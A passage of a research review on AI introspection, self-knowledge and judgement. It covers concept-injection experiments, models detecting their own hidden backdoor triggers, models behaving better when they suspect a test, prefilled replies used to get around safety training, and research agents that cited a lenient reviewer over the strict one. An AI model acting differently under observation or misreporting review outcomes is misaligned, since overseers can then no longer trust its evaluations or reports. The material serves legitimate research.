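When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification, while setting subgoals and backward chaining faded. But each of the fading behaviours persisted when the examples paired it with backtracking alone. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one combination after another until it found one that worked. Counting phrases such as "let me verify" would not have detected this.

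These results are some of the best evidence that critical thinking has parts. The team could count the behaviours separately and add them in chosen combinations, and it separated the habit of checking from knowledge of the right answers. But the results don't fully support the separability claim, because adding the habits also changed Llama's other abilities, roughly doubling the score it later reached.

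The study also doesn't show whether verification alone would have been enough, because every set of examples with real reasoning included backtracking. The useful behaviours probably depend on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied the same scheme to other models but replaced backward chaining with enumeration (going through all the cases), because backward chaining wasn't relevant to its problems. All these behaviours help a model search for the solution to a well-defined problem. The Delphi panel's idea of critical thinking was much broader, and a model that readily abandons a failing calculation may still rely on an unreliable source.

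### Predicting one's own answers

A model could learn from human text to say "wait", but not which word it would choose to complete an unfamiliar sentence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of self-knowledge by asking models, for example, what the second letter of their answer to a given prompt would be, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply at once, without first writing out the answer they were predicting.

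Researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on records of its own behaviour, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same records. They then tested both models on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

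In a second experiment, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model. GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. So its predictions could not have come only from what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it may work out that it would continue with "Fuji", and then report the second letter, "u". This would explain why the models couldn't predict whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, or name the main character of a story they hadn't yet written, since a model cannot work out a whole story before producing a word. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are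 you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

These experiments are poor evidence for convergence, because the team trained the models to predict themselves. Before that training, GPT-4o scored 32.6%, little better than always guessing the most common answer. It had apparently not learned to answer such questions in becoming a capable model, and learning to answer them did not consistently improve its results on other tests of self-knowledge. The advantage may also come only from a model's similarity to itself, as critics of such experiments have argued.

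### Describing a habit that nobody named

In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model had developed a kind of self-knowledge it was not trained to have. They trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions, with example answers that always picked the riskier option. The examples never used the word "risk", but when later asked about itself, the model described itself as risk-seeking. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained to write insecure code could likewise state "The code I write is insecure".

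The models weren't shown their earlier answers, so they couldn't have inferred their habits by rereading them. But their self-descriptions could still come from imitating people. In human writing, people who make reckless bets also tend to describe themselves as bold. If training makes a model write more like such a person, both its choices and its self-description will change, even if it never examines those choices.

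Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, investigated how small a change could produce such self-descriptions. They left a model's weights as they were and trained a small addition called a rank-1 adapter. If one layer normally turns the activations x into Wx, the adapter changes the result to

Wx + (a · x) b

Here a and b are lists of numbers that the training adjusts. The product a · x is a single number, so the adapter can only control how strongly the layer adds one fixed direction, b. One adapter of this kind was enough to make a model describe its new habit. The team could replace the adapter with steering along a single direction and keep nearly all of the effect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, other researchers found that a model can sometimes describe its habits after training that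 adjusts only a list of constants added to its activations.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the model represented its self-knowledge independently for different tasks. A model may therefore be able to describe its attitude to risk but not how it writes code. This fits the view that self-awareness is a set of mechanisms, some of them very small.

The finding that one direction is enough also fits the explanation from human writing, since a single direction might represent something like "reckless person". But it doesn't rule out the possibility that later layers detect the added direction and report it. Experiments test this more directly by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything.

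Another test would use habits that no human writer has. If a model trained to prefer options with an even number of letters could describe that rule, it could hardly have got the description by imitating a familiar type of person. Betley and colleagues found some evidence of this sort when they trained models to behave differently whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The models could sometimes tell that they had such a trigger, even when it was absent from the prompt, but they usually couldn't say what it was.

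### Noticing a test

Models also increasingly write that someone may be testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported on an experimental training run meant to improve the model's capabilities. During the run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though nobody had set out to train this behaviour.

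The demands of the task might explain the increase. Reinforcement learning consists of tests, and a model that works out the grading criteria may earn more reward. If so, training for competence would directly reward attention to signs of a test.

But the model's training data probably also contained a lot about how people test AI systems, including published test questions and stories about machines that misbehave when nobody is watching. Li and colleagues mention the general objection that apparent self-awareness in language models may be sophisticated pattern recognition. Here, the model may only have matched a contrived scenario to similar ones in that data.

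Longer reasoning may also have contributed, as it may have with "wait". Suppose a model has a 2% chance of mentioning a test in each page of reasoning. It will mention one in 2% of one-page answers but in about 20% of eleven-page answers, because 1 − 0.98¹¹ = 0.20. Counting mentions per page would help separate the effect of growing suspicion from the effect of longer reasoning.

A rise in mentions also doesn't show that the model could tell tests from real use. A model that always suspected a test would be right in every test, but it would also mistake all real use for tests. In May 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability by showing models transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them fairly well, scoring 0.83 on the scale used earlier for Ana's confidence, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.92.

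The suspicion can also affect what a model does. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models were less likely to take covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. This information meets the definition of a self-model better than the predictions about second letters do, because the model uses it. The finding also means that good behaviour in a test may overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere.

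### An experiment that could separate copying from invention

Gandhi and colleagues came closest to testing whether models copy their habits from their training text. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours, and had another model rewrite both groups in the same format. They then trained two copies of Llama on 8.3 million tokens each, one on text with the behaviours and the other on text almost without them. After reinforcement learning, the first copy did about as well as Qwen, while the second improved only a little.

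This supports the view that rewards amplify habits a model has already learned from its training text. But both copies had been pre-trained on ordinary human text, so neither had to learn rechecking from scratch. Their reinforcement learning was also short compared with R1-Zero's, and a habit learned from the task alone might take much longer to appear.

A network that has never read human text can't have copied its traits from it. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained such a network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back out of a corner. They rewarded it for progress but didn't program it to plan. The trained network solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found plans for future moves in the activations of such a network, and could change its moves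 by altering those plans. Training on a task can therefore produce planning without human examples. However, the designers had built the network to repeat its calculations before each move, which makes planning easier to learn. Planning a route is also a different ability from doubting a conclusion one has already reached.

To test where rechecking in language models comes from, a laboratory could pre-train two models on the same text, after removing from one copy every passage in which somebody checks, doubts or corrects a piece of reasoning. It would then reward both models only for right answers. Checking should help on some of the problems but not on others, such as questions about facts that the model either remembers or doesn't. If the model with the filtered text began to recheck its work only where checking helped, the task would have produced the habit. If only the other model did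 so, even after long training, the better explanation would be that it copied the habit from the text and the rewards amplified it.

The filtering would have to be extremely thorough. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per training step, or about 5.3 million in all. A habit that remained in one of every 100,000 attempts would appear about 50 times, which might be enough for training to start amplifying it.

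The laboratory should also avoid treating words such as "wait" as the sign of self-checking, since a model without human examples might check its work in an unfamiliar way. Instead, it could plant a mistake in a half-finished solution and see whether the model still reached the right answer. A similar experiment would test for awareness of being tested. The laboratory would remove any text about testing AI systems from the training data, then measure whether the model behaved differently in tests and in real use, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

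## What happens inside models when they report on themselves

Researchers can seldom tell from a model's training history whether it is describing itself or imitating people who describe themselves. For example, a model that calls itself risk-seeking after training on risky bets could be doing either. Researchers can learn more by changing the model's activations while giving it the same text. If the model then describes itself differently, the text can't have caused the difference.

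### Adding a concept to the activations

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic carried out the best-known experiment of this kind, which he reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. His method, concept injection, is a form of steering. To inject the concept of bread, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
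2. Do the same for many other words and average the results.
3. Subtract the average from the activations for bread. The resulting list of numbers, v, represents what is distinctive about bread.
4. Start a conversation that has nothing to do with bread, and add a multiple of v to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the model's answer.

The last step changes the original activations h to

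h′ = h + α × v

where α is the strength of the injection. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (5, 1, 2) for bread and (3, 1, 3) for the average word. Then v is (2, 0, −1). If the activations in the new conversation are (1, 4, 2) and the strength is 2, the injection changes them to (5, 4, 0). Real layers have thousands of numbers.

In the new conversation, the researcher explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model steered towards bread will soon write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason,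 and only then claimed to detect a thought about amphitheatres.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false claims of detecting one. In some failed trials, the injection affected the model's response even though the model did not detect it. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make a model write nonsense or claim to see dust.

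To check whether an injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model also noticed randomly chosen directions much less readily than concepts, detecting them in only 9 of 100 trials even when they were injected at a much greater strength.

Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that such an ability might help a model recognize words that someone else put in its reply. Users can write the beginning of a model's reply, which is a common way to get around its safety training. Lindsey made "bread" the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, it was more likely to claim the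 word as its own, sometimes with an invented explanation. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. The model was evidently comparing the word with its own earlier activations. This counts as a self-model in the sense used here because the model uses information about itself.

The best layer for this experiment was slightly over halfway through the network, compared with about two-thirds of the way through for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concluded that several different mechanisms probably support introspection, each possibly quite narrow.

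### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. They varied the layer and the strength, and had another model grade the answers. The percentages below leave out incoherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
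| Claimed to detect an injection, worst layer | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The false-alarm tests were small. A model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

Both models noticed injections much more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen may have been falling back on a default, since it answers "Name a word" with "apple" 97% of the time. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama almost never answers that request with "apple".

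Lederman and Mahowald argue that the mechanism for noticing an injection is insensitive to its content. If it were sensitive, wrong guesses should resemble the right answer, as "cake" resembles "bread". However, they had told the grading model to accept any related word as correct, including "cold" for "snow". This excluded close misses from the wrong guesses, so it is less surprising that the rest were unrelated to the injected concept. The large share of guesses that were "apple" is better evidence for their view.

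They also tried to change naming without changing noticing. In the standard set-up, the model replies "Ok." to the researcher's explanation. When they replaced that reply with the concept's name, such as "Bread.", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, while its rate of noticing rose by at most 11.4 points. Seeing a word unsurprisingly helps a model guess it. More surprisingly, the odd reply alone never led either model to claim an injection.

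In another test, Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the concept once Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at one of the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The researchers think the model soon gives a default guess such as "apple" unless the steering has had time to push it towards the right word.

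These experiments changed naming but left noticing largely intact. None did the reverse, so both might rely on the same mechanism, with naming just needing a stronger signal from it.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their models to people in experiments that psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. They knew they had a preference but made up the reason.

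### A readiness to say yes

Lindsey's unrelated questions may have been too easy a test. Lederman and Mahowald also found little increase in yes answers when they asked steered models questions such as whether the sun is the largest star in the universe. They then asked absurd questions in the same format as the injection test, with an explanation that half the trials were real and half were controls. At a layer and strength where Qwen was good at detecting injections, it answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt that it had hands, and in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the injection question more often than to either of these, but part of its apparent success must come from the format.

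In a further control, the steered model was shown a conversation between a researcher and another model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The steered model had no information to answer this, yet at many layers it answered yes about as often as when the question was about itself.

Lederman and Mahowald attribute this to a bias towards answering yes to prompts of this kind. Alternatively, the model may have detected something unusual but mistaken where it came from, like a person with ringing in her ears who thinks her neighbour's alarm has gone off. On either explanation, a yes at these layers is poor evidence that the model knows anything about itself in particular.

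At some earlier layers, the model said yes much more often about itself than about the other model. In a previous version of their work, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was longer. When they made the prompts about the model itself equally long, it said yes less often to those too. With a short prompt about another model, the gap was smaller but often still favoured the model itself. They are now less confident about direct access, but still think that at some layers the models detect injections more often than bias can explain.

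### What holds back the answer "yes"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the mechanism directly in open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3, and found two kinds of feature, or recurring pattern of activation. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. "Evidence carrier" features in the layers soon after the injection can suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". The paper also found that detection couldn't be explained simply by some injected directions pointing towards "Yes".

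Lederman and Mahowald's results are consistent with such gates. When their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection, but later layers reversed this. So a model may contain evidence of an injection that its answer doesn't reflect.

In Gemma, the mechanisms for naming the concept were in later layers and overlapped only weakly with those for detecting it. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the behavioural experiments alone, because it doesn't depend on which of the two tasks is harder.

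Ordinary tests may also underestimate the ability. Removing the directions associated with refusing requests improved detection by 53%. Adding a single trained vector to the activations improved it by 75%, even for concepts not used in the vector's training. Neither change caused many more false alarms. The model already had much of the ability, and its training to refuse apparently interfered with it.

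The ability appeared after pre-training. Training on example answers did not produce it, but training that raises the probability of the better of two answers could. Lindsey likewise found that models with only pre-training raised many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Imitating human text therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce this ability, though it may be enough to produce the habit of writing "wait".

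Nobody had trained these models to detect injections, which gives the convergence claim some support. But it isn't clear that the ability made them more competent. Lindsey suggests it may be a by-product of something useful, such as checking whether earlier words were the model's own.

### Whether this counts as introspection

In Lindsey's test, the injection is the only unusual thing that can happen, so a model could pass the detection part just by noticing that something is odd. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) added a second kind of oddity. The researchers injected a concept in a third of the trials, altered the prompt in another third to make the model talk about a certain word, and did neither in the rest. When asked to identify which kind of trial they were in, the models could not reliably tell an injection from an altered prompt.

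This is a serious problem for the claim that models introspect, because noticing something odd in the prompt isn't introspection. A model that treats a strange activation and a strange sentence as the same event can't report which one occurred. It may be monitoring its whole computation for surprises, wherever they come from. Such monitoring could still be useful, but it would give the model less information about itself.

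The ability may also depend on what researchers inject. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), language models do not report injected pain states. One prompt described concept injection, while another mentioned only that researchers might have altered the model's activations. Both asked the model to choose a description from a shuffled list, which prevents it from giving a default answer such as "apple". This negative result is hard to interpret, though, because the injected pattern may not represent anything that should be called pain.

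A related dispute concerns knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) varied how it described the intervention, sometimes accurately, sometimes vaguely and sometimes falsely, as a change to the model's weights. According to Lederman and Mahowald, it found that traces of an earlier injection remained in the model and helped to pick out the injected concept from a list. They object that injecting "bread" makes the word "bread" more probable anyway, so a higher probability for the right item could be a lingering effect of the injection, even if the model hadn't recognised that anyone had intervened.

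Lindsey tried to exclude such cases in his definition. He requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to do so through an internal route rather than through the model's earlier words. Suppose a researcher asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the steering then makes "love" the next word. This report meets all three conditions, but until the word appeared, nothing in the model represented the fact that it was thinking about love. Lindsey therefore adds a fourth condition, that the model must represent the fact that it is in a state before it reports that state. He says his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models do this.

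Other definitions would lead to different conclusions. Comsa and Shanahan require only that a report be accurate and that the internal state it describes help cause it, so a model could introspect by rereading its own answers. Song and colleagues require privileged access, meaning that the model can learn about its state more reliably than an outsider could with the same computation. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* calls the recent experiments very suggestive but warns that people are primed to read too much into them.

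Stephen Fleming, who studied confidence and the prefrontal cortex, has said that the distinction between thinking and thinking about thinking may have been exaggerated. If so, Lindsey's fourth condition may have no sharp boundary. Gemma's evidence carriers respond to activations and pass on a signal that later layers use, but so do most parts of a network. One could call the carriers' output a thought about a thought or just another step in the computation.

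The best results meet the definition of introspection used here, but only in a limited way. Some of the models' reports that something has changed depend on an internal change without relying on text the model has written. There is much weaker evidence that models can identify what has changed, or even recognize that the change is internal.

### Six directions called metacognitive

Researchers can also look for self-monitoring without asking the model about it. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) claim to have found six separate metacognitive states: awareness of being evaluated, self-assessed capability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and intentionality. If they are right, this is close to a list of the components of self-awareness.

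For each state, the team wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question with different introductions. For self-assessed capability, one introduction described the model as a mathematical expert, and the other as a small model that often makes mistakes. The team then trained a probe, a simple formula that uses a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict which introduction it had read. Probes on the smallest model were right 63% of the time on average, and those on the two largest Qwen models were almost always right.

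A probe that succeeds at this may have detected only the wording of the introductions. In a 30-billion-parameter model, probes could identify the effort introduction with 100% accuracy after the first layer, the perceived risk introduction with 95% and the self-assessed capability introduction with 90%. One would expect a probe to detect wording that early, but not the result of a model assessing itself. The probes also worked on a new set of factual questions, so they did not depend on the original ones. But the new questions had the same introductions, so a probe that detected only those phrases would have passed as well.

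A more convincing test would keep the wording fixed and let the model's actual reliability vary. A researcher could ask a thousand questions with no introduction and check whether the supposed direction for self-assessed capability predicts which questions the model gets wrong.

The claim that the six states are independent rests partly on geometry. The similarity of two directions a and b is

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

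which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues found an average size below 0.06 and a maximum of 0.25. But in a space with d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√d. With 5,000 dimensions, that is about 0.014. Six directions picked at random would therefore be even closer to perpendicular, and nobody would conclude that they were six mental faculties. The team also compared directions from different layers in some cases, which makes a low similarity still less informative. And when they compared the average changes in activation that the introductions caused, a single shared component accounted for 68–97% of the variation.

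Steering provides better evidence because it tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Adding the capability direction to a 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on school maths problems from 25% to 44%. Adding the effort direction to the 30-billion-parameter model shortened its answers by 28%, and accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. These percentages match 4, 7, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 16, the number of questions used in a later steering test. If these tests also used 16 questions, the gains amount to three more correct answers in the first and one more in the second.

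In that later test, the team added all six directions at once and checked whether each aspect of the answers moved as predicted. Five of the six did in the 30-billion-parameter model, and the team presents this as evidence of independent control. But across all five models the count was 16 out of 30, and chance would give 15 on average. None of the conditions used random directions for comparison.

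Some of the directions probably influence answers, especially the one for effort. But the introductions for effort were instructions to answer immediately or to show all the reasoning, so the direction may just represent an instruction to be brief. The direction for audience expertise was easy to detect in the larger models but had almost no effect when the team steered along it alone. Information that a model holds but doesn't use isn't a self-model in the sense meant here.

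### A workspace that several abilities share

The work on injections suggests that self-report depends on several narrow mechanisms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests that some self-report abilities also share machinery. Gurnee and colleagues describe a part of the activations that they call the J-space. They found it with the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.

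Mint reports that researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply. Its answer contained only the numbers, but the researchers could read other words in the J-space, including "countdown", then "half way" near the middle, and "done" after the number five.

The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory about the brain. The theory holds that most processing takes place in specialised circuits that can't access one another's results, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where many circuits can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws the same contrast between automatic processing, such as adjusting one's posture, and thoughts that a person can describe, control and reason with.

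The J-space seems to work similarly. Once it represents France, the model can use that representation to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities.

This dissociation separates fluent speech and simple recall from a group of abilities that includes reporting thoughts, holding them in mind and reasoning with them. Self-report and problem-solving are both in that group, so an engineer who removed the J-space to stop a model reporting on itself would also damage its reasoning.

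It doesn't follow that reasoning requires self-report. If an office uses one whiteboard for both plans and progress reports, removing it disrupts both, but the staff could still plan if they stopped writing reports. To test this in a model, researchers would have to block the route from the J-space to statements about the model itself while leaving the J-space's other connections intact. Something like this might be possible, because detecting an injection in Gemma depends on features that researchers can identify and alter.

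Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the research, and Anthropic invited their comments. They discussed the findings with Lindsey over several rounds, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. This exchange was useful criticism but not an independent replication. Anthropic says the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences, and it limits its claim to what Block called access consciousness.

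### Beliefs, answers and monitoring

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, February 2026) looked for a connection between what a model represents, what it answers and what it can report. The researchers gave Llama and Gemma models questions with a misleading claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. They treated "Paris" and "New York" as competing beliefs and measured how strongly each was present while the model reasoned.

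For this, they copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run of the model, where they took the place of "x" in the phrase "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, that point counted towards Paris. Repeating this for many tokens and layers gives

dominance of Paris = points that yield "Paris" / points examined

The team then subtracted the dominance of the false answer from that of the true one. On a set of factual questions, Gemma's typical difference fell from 0.45 to −0.35 when the prompt asserted the false answer, but only to 0.34 when a neutral sentence mentioned it. Attributing the false claim to an encyclopedia lowered the difference more than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post. Llama's beliefs changed less, with the false claim lowering its difference from 0.61 to 0.21.

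These beliefs also influenced the answers. When the team strengthened the losing candidate during the reasoning, the model's preference between the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task. They counted any such movement as a success, even if the final answer stayed the same.

The team calls this belief-guided agency, but it falls short of agency in the sense used here, because the model's only action was to give an answer and it never had to adjust to the results.

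To test monitoring, the team showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one of the beliefs had been, without explaining the labels. The model then labelled new questions. Accuracy ranged from 34% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. The team also injected activations representing the false answer while leaving the text unchanged. On factual questions, this raised how often Gemma gave the false belief the highest label from 17% to 47%. Llama's labels also shifted on factual questions, but not in a second task about the meaning of pronouns.

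The injection shows that Gemma's labels depend partly on its internal state. But adding a representation of New York might have the same effect as a prompt that asserted New York more forcefully. The model could then be labelling what the question seems to claim, without monitoring its own belief. *Can LLMs Introspect?* exposed the same ambiguity by mixing injections with altered prompts.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also leave open how a model would use such monitoring to revise a belief. Critical thinking depends on that step, because a model can report how strongly it leans towards New York without checking whether that leaning is justified.

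## Judgement and initiative in deployed systems

A researcher can test whether a model revises its beliefs by asking it a question with a known answer. A deployed system also has to decide which questions to ask, when the evidence is good enough, and whether to carry on. Observing deployed systems can show whether they are as good at making these decisions as they are at solving problems.

Evidence from deployed systems seldom shows why they behave as they do, because nobody runs the same system with its judgement removed, users choose which tasks to delegate, and many of the figures come from the companies that sell the systems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

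### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. These graders had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

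One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. When new data differ from the old, these models can become less accurate without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect this loss of accuracy without access to the correct answers, and would not go off for harmless changes in the data.

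Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, web access, and separate computing power for experiments. It could start subagents, check its remaining time and money, and send its paper to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times: to fix a bug in the scaffold, to extend the original deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for clearer writing.

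The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced every result. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent designing the alarm tried six approaches and abandoned all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on data it had altered. With over 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such alarm could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but chose the first after five hours because it gave some positive results.

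The reviewer built into both agents' scaffold never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they treated fatal objections much like minor ones. In their final reports, they cited a more lenient outside reviewer that had rated early drafts favourably.

### Which failures were failures of judgement

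Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure, but only some of them concern critical thinking:

| What the agents did | What they seem to have lacked |
|---|---|
| Drew broad conclusions from small tests | Judgement of evidence |
| Kept revising a paper that reviewers kept rejecting | Judgement about when to start again |
| Failed to design a better experiment after criticism | Problem-solving skill, judgement or both |
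| Stopped early with more than half the money unspent | An accurate self-model |
| Exceeded page limits and ignored rules about exploration | Memory for instructions |

The unspent money suggests a poor self-model because the agents could see their budgets at any time. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had learned from human text how long work takes people and did not recognise that they themselves could revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

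The agents could check individual results. When a new experiment seemed to overturn the negative finding about alarms, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more convincing. The agents were fairly good at checking numbers but poor at judging whether the project was answering its question. Critical thinking seems to involve two separate abilities here, although both require evaluating one's own work.

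The study had no control group of human researchers given the same question and six days, and the original authors had months. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, had their own preferred approaches, and were also co-authors of the study. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, but the graders' objections are specific enough for others to check.

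The team repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a dataset with real changes, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The research mistakes were therefore much the same with a different model and scaffold, although the budgeting mistake was different. Both models have since been superseded. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at keeping track of the original request and its restrictions, which might reduce the failures to follow instructions.

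### Research under human direction

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

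This is compatible with what Kirgis and colleagues found, because their agents had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. OpenAI's agents also needed help with narrower tasks. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company does not report how many of these interventions corrected poor judgement, and some may have supplied a missing fact or changed the request. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded.

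OpenAI found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This may reflect what researchers choose to delegate more than what the agents can do. A plan is also much shorter than the code that carries it out, so its share of the text would be small even if agents did all the planning.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar gap. The company says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. The gap may be narrowing. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that its models and its researchers chose in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The result depends on how Anthropic selected the sessions and judged the steps. It also concerns only single steps, and choosing sensible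 steps doesn't guarantee that the project itself is the right one.

Gwern's point that waiting for a person limits any gain in speed also applies to research. If people spend 40 of a project's 100 days deciding what to do, the project would still take 40.6 days if agents did the rest 100 times faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by the team behind the rejected papers, makes the same point about any remaining bottleneck.

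### Working alone and stopping to ask

Initiative is harder to measure than judgement, because an agent may stop when its user would have let it continue, or continue only because nobody was watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

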